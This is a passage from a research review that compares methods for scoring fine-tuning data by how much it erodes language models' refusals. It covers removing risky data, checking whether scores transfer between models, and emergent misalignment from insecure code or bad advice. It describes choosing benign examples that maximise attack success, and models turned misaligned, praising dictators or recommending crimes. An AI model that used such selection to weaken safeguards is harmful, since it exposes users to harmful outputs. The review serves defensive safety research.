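Compliance projection beat both gradient methods in all 18 comparisons for the top 1,000 examples across the three test sets. Its margin over two-sided anchoring ranged from 1.5 to 26 points, with a median of about 12. It also took only half an hour to score 10,000 examples, compared with three and a half hours for two-sided anchoring.

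The methods differ even more clearly on the lowest-scored examples. After training on the examples that compliance projection ranked lowest, most of the models had lower ASRs than before fine-tuning. Two-sided anchoring did well with its lowest-ranked Alpaca examples for Llama-3.1-8B, but training on the 1,000 Dolly examples it ranked lowest still led to ASRs of 32% to 56%. GradSafe ranked the Alpaca examples in the wrong order for all three models on this test set, and the error was largest for Llama-3.1-8B.

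However, an ASR below the original model's does not necessarily mean stronger refusals. The lowest-ranked Dolly examples tend to have short, factual answers, so a model trained on them may answer a harmful request too briefly to be useful, and Llama Guard may label that answer as safe.

The eighteen wins out of eighteen are also weaker evidence than eighteen independent wins would be, because the three test sets all measure the same fine-tuned models. Each method's top-slice results come from only six models. Zhang and colleagues repeated the random selections three times but give no spread for the other selections.

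Li and colleagues had already run nearly the same experiment in 2025, with the same three models, two datasets and three test sets. Their own activation score, LARF, beat two-sided anchoring, a gradient score, in 17 of 18 comparisons and tied in the other. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, LARF beat two-sided anchoring in 15 of 18. Both groups found that an activation score outperformed a gradient score, but each had designed its own activation score and had little reason to tune the gradient score for its best performance.

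Results also vary widely with how a group implements anchoring. After training Llama-3.1-8B on the top 1,000 examples from Dolly, Li and colleagues measured an ASR of 50.5% on HarmBench, while Zhang and colleagues measured 73.5%. That 23-point gap is about twice the median margin by which compliance projection won.

### Errors in the published tables

Some of the figures in *DataShield* can't be right, and they affect which comparisons are usable.

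The clearest problem is that the results for SEAL, a method that trains a separate model to rank the data, are identical for the top 1,000 and bottom 1,000 examples in 16 of 18 cases, although the two sets contain different examples. The figures for the bottom 1,000 also exactly match those Li and colleagues had published for SEAL's top 1,000. Zhang and colleagues seem to have reused those figures in both tables, so their selection results provide no new evidence about SEAL.

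One of the two mismatches probably comes from two swapped figures. For Qwen2.5-7B trained on the top examples from Alpaca, the HEx-PHI figure listed under two-sided anchoring is 6.55%, which is what Li and colleagues report for SEAL. The 15.17% listed under SEAL is therefore probably the figure for anchoring. Compliance projection scored 23.45%, which is higher than both.

The random baseline is also suspect. For each of the three models, training on random examples gives the same ASR on HEx-PHI for Alpaca as for Dolly, to two decimal places. The random results for Dolly are also far lower than those of Li and colleagues. For Llama-3.1-8B on DirectHarm4, the ASR is 21.5% rather than 54.0%. Compared with this baseline, the lowest-ranked Dolly examples from two-sided anchoring appear more harmful than random ones for every model and test set. Compared with the random results from Li and colleagues,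 they are about as harmful for Llama-3-8B and mostly less harmful for the other two models.

The comparisons between compliance projection, LARF and the two gradient methods still hold after these checks, but the comparisons with SEAL do not. The numbers from Li and colleagues are a better measure of how much worse the top-scored examples are than random ones.

Reused figures can also make one experiment look like several. In *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss*, Du, Li and Yang (2026) use the same 1,000-example design to test a learned selector. They train one copy of a model on the benign data and another on the benign data plus refusals of 100 harmful requests. An example counts as risky if its answer is less probable under the copy that also learned the refusals. A small network then learns to predict this rating for new examples.

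The selector had the highest ASR in 14 of 18 comparisons. But the columns for random selection, GradSafe and two-sided anchoring repeat those of Li and colleagues exactly, so they don't count as a replication. Du and colleagues also leave out LARF, which had a higher average ASR over the 18 tests in the original table (57.8%) than the new selector (53.6%).

### Removing the riskiest fifth

Removing the risky examples and training on the rest is a more practical test, because few people want to train on the thousand most dangerous ones. Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 examples at random from each dataset, removed the 20% that each method scored highest, and fine-tuned the models on the remaining 8,000. The table gives the ASR on DirectHarm4 in per cent.

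| Model | Dataset | No filtering | GradSafe | Two-sided anchoring | LARF | Compliance projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Alpaca | 23.8 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 15.0 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 61.8 | 58.3 | 52.0 | 39.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dolly | 80.5 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 50.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alpaca | 61.8 | 59.8 | 60.3 | 34.8 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Dolly | 78.5 | 74.3 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

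Llama-3-8B with Dolly is missing from the table because its gradient results are unusable. On all three test sets, its GradSafe figures are identical to those for Qwen2.5-7B with Dolly, and its two-sided anchoring figures are identical to those for Qwen2.5-7B with no filtering. The Llama rows are probably the copies, because the numbers fit Qwen better, where GradSafe gives a small improvement. This makes the last row of the table slightly doubtful too, but doesn't affect the four rows above it.

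In those four rows, compliance projection is again the best filter, beating two-sided anchoring by 3.5 to 33.5 points. For Qwen2.5-7B with Alpaca, anchoring barely helped. But even with the best filter, both models trained on Dolly complied with about half of the harmful requests, compared with around a tenth before fine-tuning. Much of the damage must come from the 80% of examples that every method would keep or rank lower, a part of the ranking that tests of the extremes don't cover.

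The table also has no column for removing a random fifth of the data, which can lower the ASR by itself. Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) included this control in a July paper that is also called *DataShield* but describes a different method. When they removed 20% of Dolly at random before training Gemma-2-27B, the ASR on HEx-PHI fell from 55.1% to 42.3%.

Wu, Qi and colleagues tested four newer or larger models, averaged over several seeds, and found a much smaller gap between gradients and activations than the June paper did. After they filtered Dolly with two-sided anchoring, which uses gradients, the ASR on HarmBench was between 27.8% and 29.1% for the four models. With LARF, which uses activations, it was between 25.4% and 28.4%. With unfiltered Dolly, it was between 38.4% and 78.5%. LARF had the lower ASR in seven of eight comparisons over two test sets, but never by more than four points.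 If these results are typical, the advantage of activations over gradients is real but small, and the much larger gaps in the June paper are partly due to how Zhang and colleagues ran the gradient method.

Wu, Qi and colleagues also confirmed that filtering data by comparing it only with harmful answers can make a model less safe. They represented harmful answers and refusals by 16 activation directions each, and tried scoring the data against only one set. When they removed the examples closest to harmful answers, Qwen3-4B's attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench was 46.4%, compared with 42.5% when they removed nothing. Gemma-3-12B also got worse.

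Filtering makes less difference when the dataset covers a single task. Li and colleagues removed 2,000 of 10,000 examples from collections of programming, medical and mathematical questions. Compared with removing examples at random, LARF lowered the ASR on DirectHarm4 by at most six points and often by less than one. Two-sided anchoring sometimes raised the ASR. The largest increase was for Llama-3.1-8B on the medical questions, from 11.0% to 20.5%. Changing the seed could produce differences as large as most of these.

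### Long answers and open questions

The examples with the highest activation scores consistently have long answers. Li and colleagues found that answers in Alpaca average 138 tokens, while those in the top 1,000 for each of their three models average between 333 and 354. Point-by-point answers make up 28% of the dataset but between 52% and 87% of the top 1,000. Li and colleagues suggest that because refusals are usually short, training on long, structured answers disrupts the model's tendency to refuse.

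Zhang and colleagues used Dolly's category labels to compare the contents of the top and bottom 1,000 examples. Brainstorming and open or general questions were over-represented in the top 1,000. Classification, information extraction and questions about a supplied passage made up most of the bottom 1,000. One high-ranked example is a long, emotional reflection on parenting, and one low-ranked example is a question about whether cats have wings. The pattern was much the same for all three models.

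This could mean that open questions teach a model to comply, as Zhang and colleagues believe. It could also mean that the compliance direction partly measures length. If the harmful answers used to compute it were longer than the refusals, long benign answers could score high just because of their length. Wang and colleagues found that the shortest answers in Dolly did the least damage, so ranking by length might reproduce part of the result. How much is unknown, because none of the methods in the comparison ranks by length alone.

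Some of the top-scored examples are not entirely innocent either. In one, a user asks how to trick their mother into thinking they are ill, and the answer explains how to fake a fever with a thermometer and a lightbulb. Another lists quick ways to lose all of one's money. Zhang and colleagues don't describe a keyword filter like the one that He and colleagues used.

Leftovers like these may explain why Llama Guard, used as a plain text filter, did surprisingly well. Its top 1,000 examples did more damage than those from two-sided anchoring in 10 of 18 comparisons, even though it selects the same examples for every model. Fine-tuning on its top 1,000 examples from Dolly led to an ASR on DirectHarm4 of 82.5% for Llama-3-8B but only 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

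### No test yet of evil or sycophancy

All these projection results use directions built from refusals and harmful answers. Apparently no one has published an experiment that ranks benign data by an evil or sycophancy vector, trains on the highest- and lowest-scored examples, and measures refusals.

The closest work on the evil direction, *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), studies a model already fine-tuned to be evil. Successful jailbreaks that suited the evil persona pushed the model's answers far along the evil direction, while direct harmful requests that failed left them near the baseline. The evil direction therefore tracks one way such a model comes to give harmful answers. This doesn't show that lists and brainstorming questions push an ordinary model the same way.

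A persona vector may also be a poor substitute for the compliance direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) compares a vector for a compliant persona with the direction that represents refusal. If the two were opposites, their cosine would be −1. It was −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, so the directions are nearly perpendicular. If a compliant persona overlaps so little with refusal, an evil or sycophantic one may not overlap much more.

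The missing experiment would take little extra work. It would reuse Zhang and colleagues' procedure, changing only the direction, and twelve more fine-tuning runs per trait would cover the top and bottom 1,000 examples for the same three models and two datasets.

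## Experiments that test the whole ranking and its transfer between models

Wang and colleagues tested the whole ranking, not just its extremes. They took 5,000 examples from Dolly or Alpaca, ranked them with each score, and split each ranking into five groups of 1,000. They trained a separate copy of the model on each group. If a score works, the attack success rate (ASR) should fall from each group to the next.

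A ranking unrelated to the damage would put five groups in the right order about once in 120 tries, so a score is unlikely to pass by luck. But a good score can easily fail when neighbouring groups do similar damage, because the test gives one result per group and changing the random seed alone can move an ASR by several points. One version of SQSD failed on Llama-2 by three answers at one step and one at another, out of 550 harmful questions. The gap between the first and fifth groups is therefore worth reporting alongside the order.

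### Five groups, three models

SQSD scores an example by whether a training step on it moves the weights towards a harmful model or a safer one. Wang and colleagues compared it with older scores and with a reward model, which is trained to rate how safe an answer is. The reward model's score depends only on the example's text, so it is the same whichever model is fine-tuned on that example.

The table shows the ASR after training on the first group minus the ASR after training on the fifth, in percentage points. A negative number means that the group ranked safest led to a higher ASR than the group ranked riskiest. A tick means that the ASR never rose from one group to the next.

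| Score | Qwen3-8B, Dolly | Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | Llama-2-7B, Dolly | Llama-2-7B, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided anchoring | −12.2 | −3.5 | +39.6 ✓ | +6.4 | +10.5 | −0.7 |
| Self-Inf-N | +27.5 | −22.9 | −4.7 | +38.4 | +1.8 | −1.1 |
| Representation matching | −16.0 | +6.2 | +23.3 | −22.0 | +2.7 | +9.5 |
| LARF | +83.1 | +11.8 | +50.2 | +59.8 | −0.4 | −1.6 |
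| Reward model | +54.4 | +43.8 | +47.5 | +54.4 | +44.4 ✓ | +18.2 |
| SQSD, Aegis direction | +42.5 ✓ | +38.4 ✓ | +62.5 | +41.1 ✓ | +43.3 ✓ | +38.9 ✓ |
| SQSD, BeaverTails direction | +68.7 ✓ | +47.6 ✓ | +75.1 ✓ | +65.5 ✓ | +44.9 ✓ | +29.8 |

SQSD ranked the groups correctly in 10 of 12 cases, partly because Wang and colleagues sometimes changed its starting checkpoint when its scores failed to predict the damage. They did not do this for the other methods. Two-sided anchoring ranked the groups correctly once, for Llama-3.1-8B with Dolly. None of these methods projects onto a persona vector. The closest is LARF, which compares an example's activations with those of harmful answers and refusals.

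For Qwen3-8B, training on the Dolly group that anchoring scored highest led to an ASR of only 3.5%, but training on the middle group led to 38.7%. The gap alone doesn't show this failure. SQSD without its scaling step, which ranked short answers highest, showed a similar pattern. Anchoring may also have ranked short answers highest, but Wang and colleagues don't give the answer lengths for its groups.

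Wang and colleagues also tested the same trained models on AdvBench and HEx-PHI. For Qwen3-8B, anchoring's gap was negative with both fine-tuning datasets on all three tests. For Llama-3.1-8B with Alpaca, its gap was +6.4 on the main test, −19.6 on AdvBench and +1.7 on HEx-PHI, so that cell of the table is weak evidence either way. LARF did better on AdvBench, where it put the groups in order for Qwen3-8B with both fine-tuning datasets.

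LARF failed on Llama-2 in all three tests, with gaps ranging from −5.9 to +4.1 points. The choice of layer may explain this. Wang and colleagues chose layer 11 for this model, the lowest layer they searched, so a layer just below it might work better. Their formula also uses an inner product, which gives large activations more weight than the cosine that Li and colleagues use. LARF's failure is therefore only weak evidence that activation scores can't work on Llama-2.

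The results for the five groups also suggest that the damage an example does may depend on the examples it is grouped with. If every example did a fixed amount of damage, the average ASR over the groups would be about the same for every score, because together the groups always contain the same 5,000 examples. For Qwen3-8B with Dolly, the average was 19.7% for the reward model's groups and 37.6% for LARF's. LARF may put similar examples together, which would fit the earlier finding that clusters of similar examples do extra damage. But ASRs aren't strictly additive, and these are single runs.

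### A score that reads only the text

The reward model's result weakens the case for using gradients more than any other. Its average gap was 43.8 points, compared with 49.9 for SQSD across its two versions. SQSD averaged 44.5 with the Aegis direction, nearly the same as the reward model, and 55.3 with the BeaverTails direction. Anchoring averaged 6.7, and the reward model had a larger gap than anchoring in all six combinations of model and dataset.

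Most of the reward model's success comes from its first group. Qwen3-8B had an ASR of 50.7% after training on that group from Alpaca, and between 6.0% and 9.8% after training on each of the other four, which were ranked in the wrong order. SQSD is better at ordering the middle of a dataset. A company that only wants to remove the riskiest fifth might do about as well with the reward model, which doesn't need a harmful model, a safer model or a pilot run.

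One explanation is that Alpaca and Dolly contain some mildly unsafe answers, which a model trained to rate safety should find. Wang and colleagues don't describe removing such examples first. If a few hundred of them cause most of the damage in the first group, then every score partly detects ordinary unsafe text. Repeating the test without the examples that the reward model rates as unsafe would show how much else SQSD can find.

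Text alone is still not enough for choosing between datasets, because the order of GSM8K and Code-Alpaca depends on the model.

### Why anchoring did well elsewhere

Anchoring performed much better in He and colleagues' experiments and in the June 2026 paper *DataShield*. The three set-ups differ in almost every respect.

| | He and colleagues | *DataShield* (June) | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
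| Examples per training run | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of the dataset in the top group | under 1% | 2% to 7% | 20% |
| Passes over the data | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Training steps | 25 | about 190 | 1,250 |
| Weights trained | All | LoRA | LoRA |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |

The number of examples is not the main cause. The June experiments also used 1,000 examples per run, and anchoring's top 1,000 did more damage than its bottom 1,000 in all 18 comparisons.

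Model family can't explain the whole conflict either, because both studies tested Llama-2-7B-Chat. With Alpaca, He and colleagues found a gap of 62.7 points between the top and bottom 100 for this model, while Wang and colleagues found a gap of −0.7 points between their first and fifth groups. Some difference in procedure must have changed the result.

Testing a fifth of the data instead of the extremes probably explains some of the difference. If anchoring correctly identifies only the top 1% or 2%, a group of 1,000 out of 5,000 mixes those examples with many that anchoring ranks almost at random. This would shrink the gap towards zero, but it would not make the gap negative, as it was for Qwen3-8B, or put the worst group in the middle of the ranking.

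Longer training is another plausible cause, since anchoring relies on the weights barely moving. Wang and colleagues trained for 50 times as many steps as He and colleagues. But anchoring ranked the Dolly groups correctly for Llama-3.1-8B after the same 1,250 steps, so longer training does not always make it fail. Nobody has varied the length of training over this range with everything else held constant.

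The learning rate changes how much damage fine-tuning does. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the Dolly group that SQSD scored highest, the ASR was 71.3% at their usual rate and 13.9% at a fifth of that rate. SQSD ranked the groups correctly at every rate they tried. They did not repeat the test with anchoring, so it is unknown how sensitive anchoring is to the learning rate.

The starting checkpoint explains part of SQSD's lead. Using a less sensitive checkpoint roughly halved SQSD's gap for Qwen3-8B with Dolly, but SQSD remained far ahead of anchoring. Anchoring has not been tested at the late checkpoint that SQSD used. If its ranking improved greatly there, the cause of its weaker results would be the use of the original weights, not the comparison of gradients with a few reference examples.

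Finally, Wang and colleagues tested their own reimplementation of anchoring, which doubles the weight of refusals and whose description does not mention the limit to the first ten tokens. Results from another group suggest that these details matter. *DataShield* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, July 2026) used the original code to filter Dolly for Qwen3-4B. Removing the fifth of the examples that anchoring ranked riskiest led to an ASR of 28.5% on HarmBench, compared with 34.8% for removing a random fifth. The benefit is modest and the model is smaller than Qwen3-8B, but the result makes it less likely that anchoring simply fails on Qwen3.

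### Using one model's scores for another

If a score transferred between models, a company could score its data once on a small model and reuse the result. Wang and colleagues tested whether SQSD scores transfer by ranking the data with one model and training another on it. The table gives the ASR in per cent for each group, from highest-scored to lowest.

| Scores from | Model trained | Dataset | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
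|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Alpaca | 42.6 | 27.3 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Dolly | 79.6 | 71.1 | 33.6 | 28.4 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Dolly | 55.1 | 22.2 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Dolly | 28.9 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B with LoRA | Qwen3-8B, all weights | Dolly | 10.7 | 7.8 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

The ASR never rises from one group to the next, which is impressive for single runs. However, the scores work less well when transferred between model families. Llama-3.1-8B had an ASR of 4.7% after training on the Dolly group that its own SQSD scores ranked safest, but 28.0% after training on the group that Qwen3-8B's scores ranked safest. For Qwen3-8B with Alpaca, the gap was 40.9 points with another model's scores and 47.6 with its own, a difference that could be due to chance.

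The last row is a weaker test than it looks because Wang and colleagues trained all the weights at a tenth of the learning rate they used for LoRA, so even the riskiest group did little damage. Full fine-tuning did far more damage in Cao and colleagues' experiments, and it is not yet known whether LoRA-based scores would still predict the damage there.

He et al. had already tried something similar. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat to choose sets of 100 examples, then trained three other models on them. The figures are attack success rates in per cent, averaged over five seeds.

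| Model trained | Dataset | Random 100 | Top 100 by gradients | Top 100 by activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (source) | Alpaca | 13.0 | 66.5 | 71.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | Alpaca | 28.8 | 61.8 | 71.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Alpaca | 25.9 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Gemma-7B | Alpaca | 34.2 | 48.8 | 49.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | Dolly | 19.7 | 64.3 | 63.1 |

The selections did more damage than random examples in every model, but their advantage shrank outside the Llama-2 family. For gradient-based selection, it fell from 53.5 points in the source model to 14.6 in Gemma-7B. Some of that drop may come from the lower learning rate that He and colleagues used for Gemma. They also didn't train the other models on the lowest-scored examples, so these results cover only dangerous data, not safe data.

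The Dolly examples chosen using the smaller model's activations did about twice as much damage to the 13B model (63.1%) as to the smaller model itself (31.8%). So selected examples can harm other models even when they have a weak effect on the source model.

### Averaging over several models

Wu, Qi and colleagues designed their score to transfer between models. They argue that a single model's score partly reflects that model's quirks, and that averaging over several models should cancel these out. They score data with Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, then use the scores to filter data for other models.

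In each source model, they find the three layers where scaling the weights changes refusals most, and join the last-token activations from those layers into one vector $h$. They collect these vectors for 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, and for the same requests with refusals. For each set, they keep the 16 directions that account for most of the vectors' squared length. If the columns of $U$ are those directions, the alignment of a training example with the set is

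$$\phi(h,U) = \frac{\lVert U U^\top h \rVert^2}{\lVert h \rVert^2}$$

An example's alignment with a subspace is the share of its vector's squared length that lies in the subspace, which is spanned by the 16 directions. The example's risk is its alignment with the harmful subspace minus its alignment with the refusal subspace, averaged over the three models. If the vector is $h = (0.6, 0.8)$, the harmful subspace is the first axis and the refusal subspace is the second, the difference is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28.

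Each model keeps its own subspace, and only the final scores are averaged across models. The formula gives $h$ and $-h$ the same alignment, unlike projection onto a compliance direction, where the sign distinguishes compliance from refusal.

Wu, Qi and colleagues removed the riskiest fifth of Dolly and fine-tuned four new models on the rest. The table shows ASRs on HarmBench in per cent. "Borrowed" means that another model computed the scores, and "own" means that the model being trained did.

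| Model trained | No filter | Random fifth removed | Anchoring, borrowed | Anchoring, own | LARF, borrowed | LARF, own | Subspace score, borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 78.5 | 73.1 | 47.1 | 27.8 | 35.6 | 26.3 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.5 | 34.8 | 32.7 | 28.5 | 28.5 | 25.4 | 16.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 63.2 | 49.8 | 36.8 | 28.1 | 32.2 | 28.4 | 18.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 38.4 | 29.3 | 18.8 | 29.1 | 21.3 | 26.3 | 11.6 |

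For three of the four models, scores borrowed from another model worked less well than the model's own. Borrowing hurt anchoring more than LARF, which suggests that gradients are more specific to a model than activations. Gemma-3-12B is a strange exception, since anchoring with its own gradients was no better than removing data at random, while borrowed gradients lowered the ASR by another ten points. Oddly, anchoring with each model's own gradients gave almost the same ASR for all four, although the unfiltered results range from 38% to 79%.

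The subspace score gave the lowest ASR for every model, even though it never used the model being trained. Its ASR was one point lower than that of LARF with the model's own activations for Phi-3-medium, and 9 to 15 points lower for the others. Compared with removing a random fifth of the data, it also lowered the ASR of much larger models, from 28.7% to 17.6% for Qwen2.5-72B and from 64.8% to 37.8% for Llama-3-70B. Scoring Dolly took about an hour, while anchoring with the gradients of Gemma-2-27B took more than eight.

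It is less certain why the score works. Wu, Qi and colleagues credit its use of 16 directions instead of a single average, and report much higher ASRs for a version based on averages. But that version's figures are identical to the borrowed LARF results for all three models in the comparison. If that version is LARF, it also uses different layers and source models, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. How the models' scores are combined also seems to matter. Taking the lowest of the three scores for each example, instead of the average, raised the ASR for Qwen3-4B from 16.1% to 31.5%, not much better than random filtering.

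### Do the models agree?

Wu, Qi and colleagues also compared the risk scores from their three source models and Gemma-2-9B. For Alpaca, the riskiest fifths chosen by each pair of models had an average overlap of 0.51, which is the number of examples both models chose divided by the number either chose. A pair therefore shared about two thirds of its choices, compared with one fifth expected by chance. But the average correlation between the full rankings was only 0.08. For Dolly, the overlap was 0.42 and the correlation was 0.22.

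These numbers are consistent only if the models rank the examples outside the overlap very differently. For Alpaca, the overlap would produce a correlation of nearly 0.3 even if the models ranked everything else independently. So scores may transfer well enough to remove the worst examples, but not to rank the rest. In the five-group results, however, SQSD's whole ranking carried over between Llama and Qwen. SQSD uses gradients and trained reference models, and nobody has published the correlation between two models' SQSD scores.

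The models' selections differ partly in the kinds of task they contain. In Dolly, the selections for Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 included many general questions and brainstorming tasks. Mistral's included more information extraction, and Gemma-2's included more summaries. The June paper found information extraction among the safest examples for Llama and Qwen models.

Wu, Qi and colleagues print examples that suggest why the extremes transfer. The high-risk ones include a list of quotations, a list of body parts someone might want to change, and signs that a partner is cheating. The low-risk ones include answers that decline to give an opinion and answers that say the speaker is a computer and doesn't dream. An answer that already resembles a refusal should help preserve refusals in almost any model, and a reader could spot it without computing an activation.

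### What is known for each model family

The evidence is uneven across families. "Extremes" means training on the highest- and lowest-scored examples, and "filtering" means removing the riskiest fifth. The last column covers tests on any data because none of those tests used benign data.

| Family | Anchoring and SQSD | Projection or similarity based on refusals and compliance | Evil or sycophancy projection |
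|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Anchoring worked at the extremes but not across five groups; SQSD worked | Representation matching worked on Alpaca but not GSM8K; LARF failed; compliance projection untested | Untested |
| Llama-3 and 3.1 | Anchoring worked at the extremes, and across five groups only on Dolly; SQSD worked on 3.1 | Compliance projection did best at the extremes; LARF had large gaps but the wrong order | Bad-character data only |
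| Qwen2.5 | Anchoring worked at the extremes; SQSD untested | Compliance projection and LARF beat anchoring | Bad-character data only |
| Qwen3 | Anchoring failed on 8B and helped a little on 4B; SQSD worked | LARF had a large gap on Dolly and a small one on Alpaca; subspace filtering worked on 4B | Untested |
| Gemma | Anchoring filtered well for Gemma-2 but not Gemma-3; SQSD untested | LARF and subspace filtering helped; compliance projection untested | Untested |
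| Phi-3 | Anchoring filtered well; SQSD untested | LARF and subspace filtering helped; compliance projection untested | Untested |
| OLMo-2 | Untested | Untested | Untested |

The entries for bad-character data refer to Kowal and colleagues, who used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Compliance projection, the strongest activation score at the extremes, has never been tried on the five-group test. OLMo-2 is the most useful family to add, because fine-tuning on arithmetic weakened its refusals but barely affected those of most other models. A score computed with Llama or Qwen would probably rate that arithmetic as safe, so testing OLMo-2 would show whether a model's own gradients or activations can identify harmful data that other models' scores miss.

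## Experiments on data that teach a bad character

Researchers have tested projections onto the evil and sycophancy vectors mostly on data with an obvious fault, such as dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong answers to arithmetic problems. These tests measure how evil or sycophantic a model's answers become after training, not how often the model refuses harmful requests.

Researchers study such data because of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in many other contexts. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate of such answers was 20% on eight selected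 questions but only 6% on a wider set of 48, so rates from different question sets are not comparable.

One explanation is that a model can already imitate bad characters, and that bad data push it towards one of them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a "toxic persona" feature in the model's activations controls emergent misalignment more strongly than any other feature and helps predict which models will show it. If so, a trait direction is a natural tool for finding dangerous data. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026), Chen and colleagues proposed using persona vectors to flag suspicious datasets before fine-tuning.

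### Removing examples and training again

Kowal and colleagues compared projections with gradient methods on four datasets: opinions, medical advice, code and GSM8K arithmetic. Half of each dataset was misaligned. For example, one medical answer recommends skipping every third dose of insulin, and one arithmetic answer says a girl sold twice as many clips in May as in April, when the problem says she sold half as many. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each mixture with LoRA, and a judge scored the models' answers for evil and sycophancy from 0 to 100.

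They then ranked the examples with each method, removed some from the top or the bottom of the ranking, and trained a new copy of the model on the rest. Training Qwen on only the top 10% to 20% could make it more evil than training it on the whole mixture. With the code data, the whole mixture gave an evil score of about 1, and a selected subset gave a score about ten times as high.

For the evil trait in Qwen, the results depended on how close the training data were to the test questions. Both projections did better than ordinary influence functions on medical advice and opinions. On the flawed arithmetic, raw projection sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and projection difference was less reliable than influence functions. One would expect this if a wrong sum contains little that looks evil. Projection difference may have done better than raw projection because subtracting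 the model's own, usually correct, answer isolates the mistake.

Concept Influence, which combines a trait direction with gradients, did best for evil in Qwen on all four datasets, but it was not always best elsewhere. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. In Llama, ordinary influence functions did worse for both traits than the methods that use a trait direction, and raw projection did well. The insecure code did not make Llama misaligned, so there was no misalignment to predict. The conclusion that gradients are more robust than projections therefore fits Qwen's results for evil better than Llama's results.

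Projections may also be more useful for prediction than these comparisons suggest, because both gradient methods used the fine-tuned model's answers as their target.

### Ranking examples that are all bad

When half the data are misaligned, a score can succeed just by separating the two halves, which an ordinary text classifier might do as well. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* by using datasets in which every example is bad. They trained OLMo 3 7B with LoRA on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and repeated the main tests with bad advice about cars and education. A judge rated the models' answers to 44 questions. About 45% of answers were misaligned after training on the career advice, compared with less than 5% for the original model.

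To build the target for their influence scores, they collected ten answers to each question from the misaligned model and weighted each answer's gradient by the difference between its rating and the average for that question. Aligned and misaligned answers therefore get weights with opposite signs, much as refusals and harmful answers do in two-sided anchoring.

They compared these scores with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers. The table shows the results after they removed 20% of the career advice and trained again. Each figure comes from 12 training runs, so a difference of five points is easier to trust here than in most experiments on benign data.

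| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after training |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20% according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful 20% according to WildGuard | about 47% |

WildGuard was good at recognising bad advice, even though it was poor at predicting how much damage that advice would do. On a mixture of half good and half bad advice, it identified the bad examples with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for the influence scores. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one.)

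It is less clear which method filters the mixture better. Paulo and colleagues write that WildGuard changed the misalignment rate as much as the influence scores did, but they also write that the influence scores filtered better. The stronger evidence for influence scores comes from the data in which every example is bad.

Several other findings bear on gradient scores in general:

- A plain cosine between gradients worked almost as well as influence scores that correct for curvature. The scores for safety erosion also leave out curvature, and this result suggests that they lose little by it.
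- Neither the length of an example nor its loss predicted much. Clearly wrong and overconfident advice tended to be more influential, but filtering by those qualities had a smaller effect than filtering by influence.
- The middle of the ranking was informative too. When they divided the data into ten groups by influence and trained on each, the top group led to a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than random data, and the bottom group to a rate about 20 points lower. The rate did not fall at every step, but the trend ran through the whole range.
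- Low influence did not mean harmless. Training on a low-ranked 5% of the data still produced a misalignment rate of about 20%, compared with up to 60% for a high-ranked 5%.

The scores worked best on the model that computed them. Filtering OLMo's data with scores from a Qwen or Llama model generally had less effect than using OLMo's own scores, and the same was true when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were retrained on data filtered with another model's scores. Most models' rankings of the car advice correlated with each other at 0.3 to 0.6, but some correlations were negative for career and education advice. Rankings from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so chance explains only part of the disagreement between models. Models from the same family did not clearly agree more than models from different families.

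This is the best evidence that gradients can rank data finely, but it doesn't show that they can do so before training, because the gradients came from a model that had already trained on the bad advice. The target was also that model's own answers. The comparison did not include a persona vector.

### Insecure code and harmless chat

Reddy and colleagues used gradients to look for a link between insecure code and the harmful answers that training on it leads to. They used two models that other researchers had trained on insecure code, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and a Qwen model specialised for code. They collected clearly misaligned answers from each model to questions unrelated to programming. They then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by how similar their gradients were to those of the misaligned answers.

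The insecure example scored higher in 86.5% of random pairs for Mistral (an AUC of 0.865) but in only 60.4% for Qwen. Guessing would give 50%. The scores may also reflect the training itself, since both models had already learned to write the insecure code and not the secure code. Reddy and colleagues did not retrain a model on the selected examples in this test, so the test shows a connection between the data and the behaviour but does not show that the score predicts damage.

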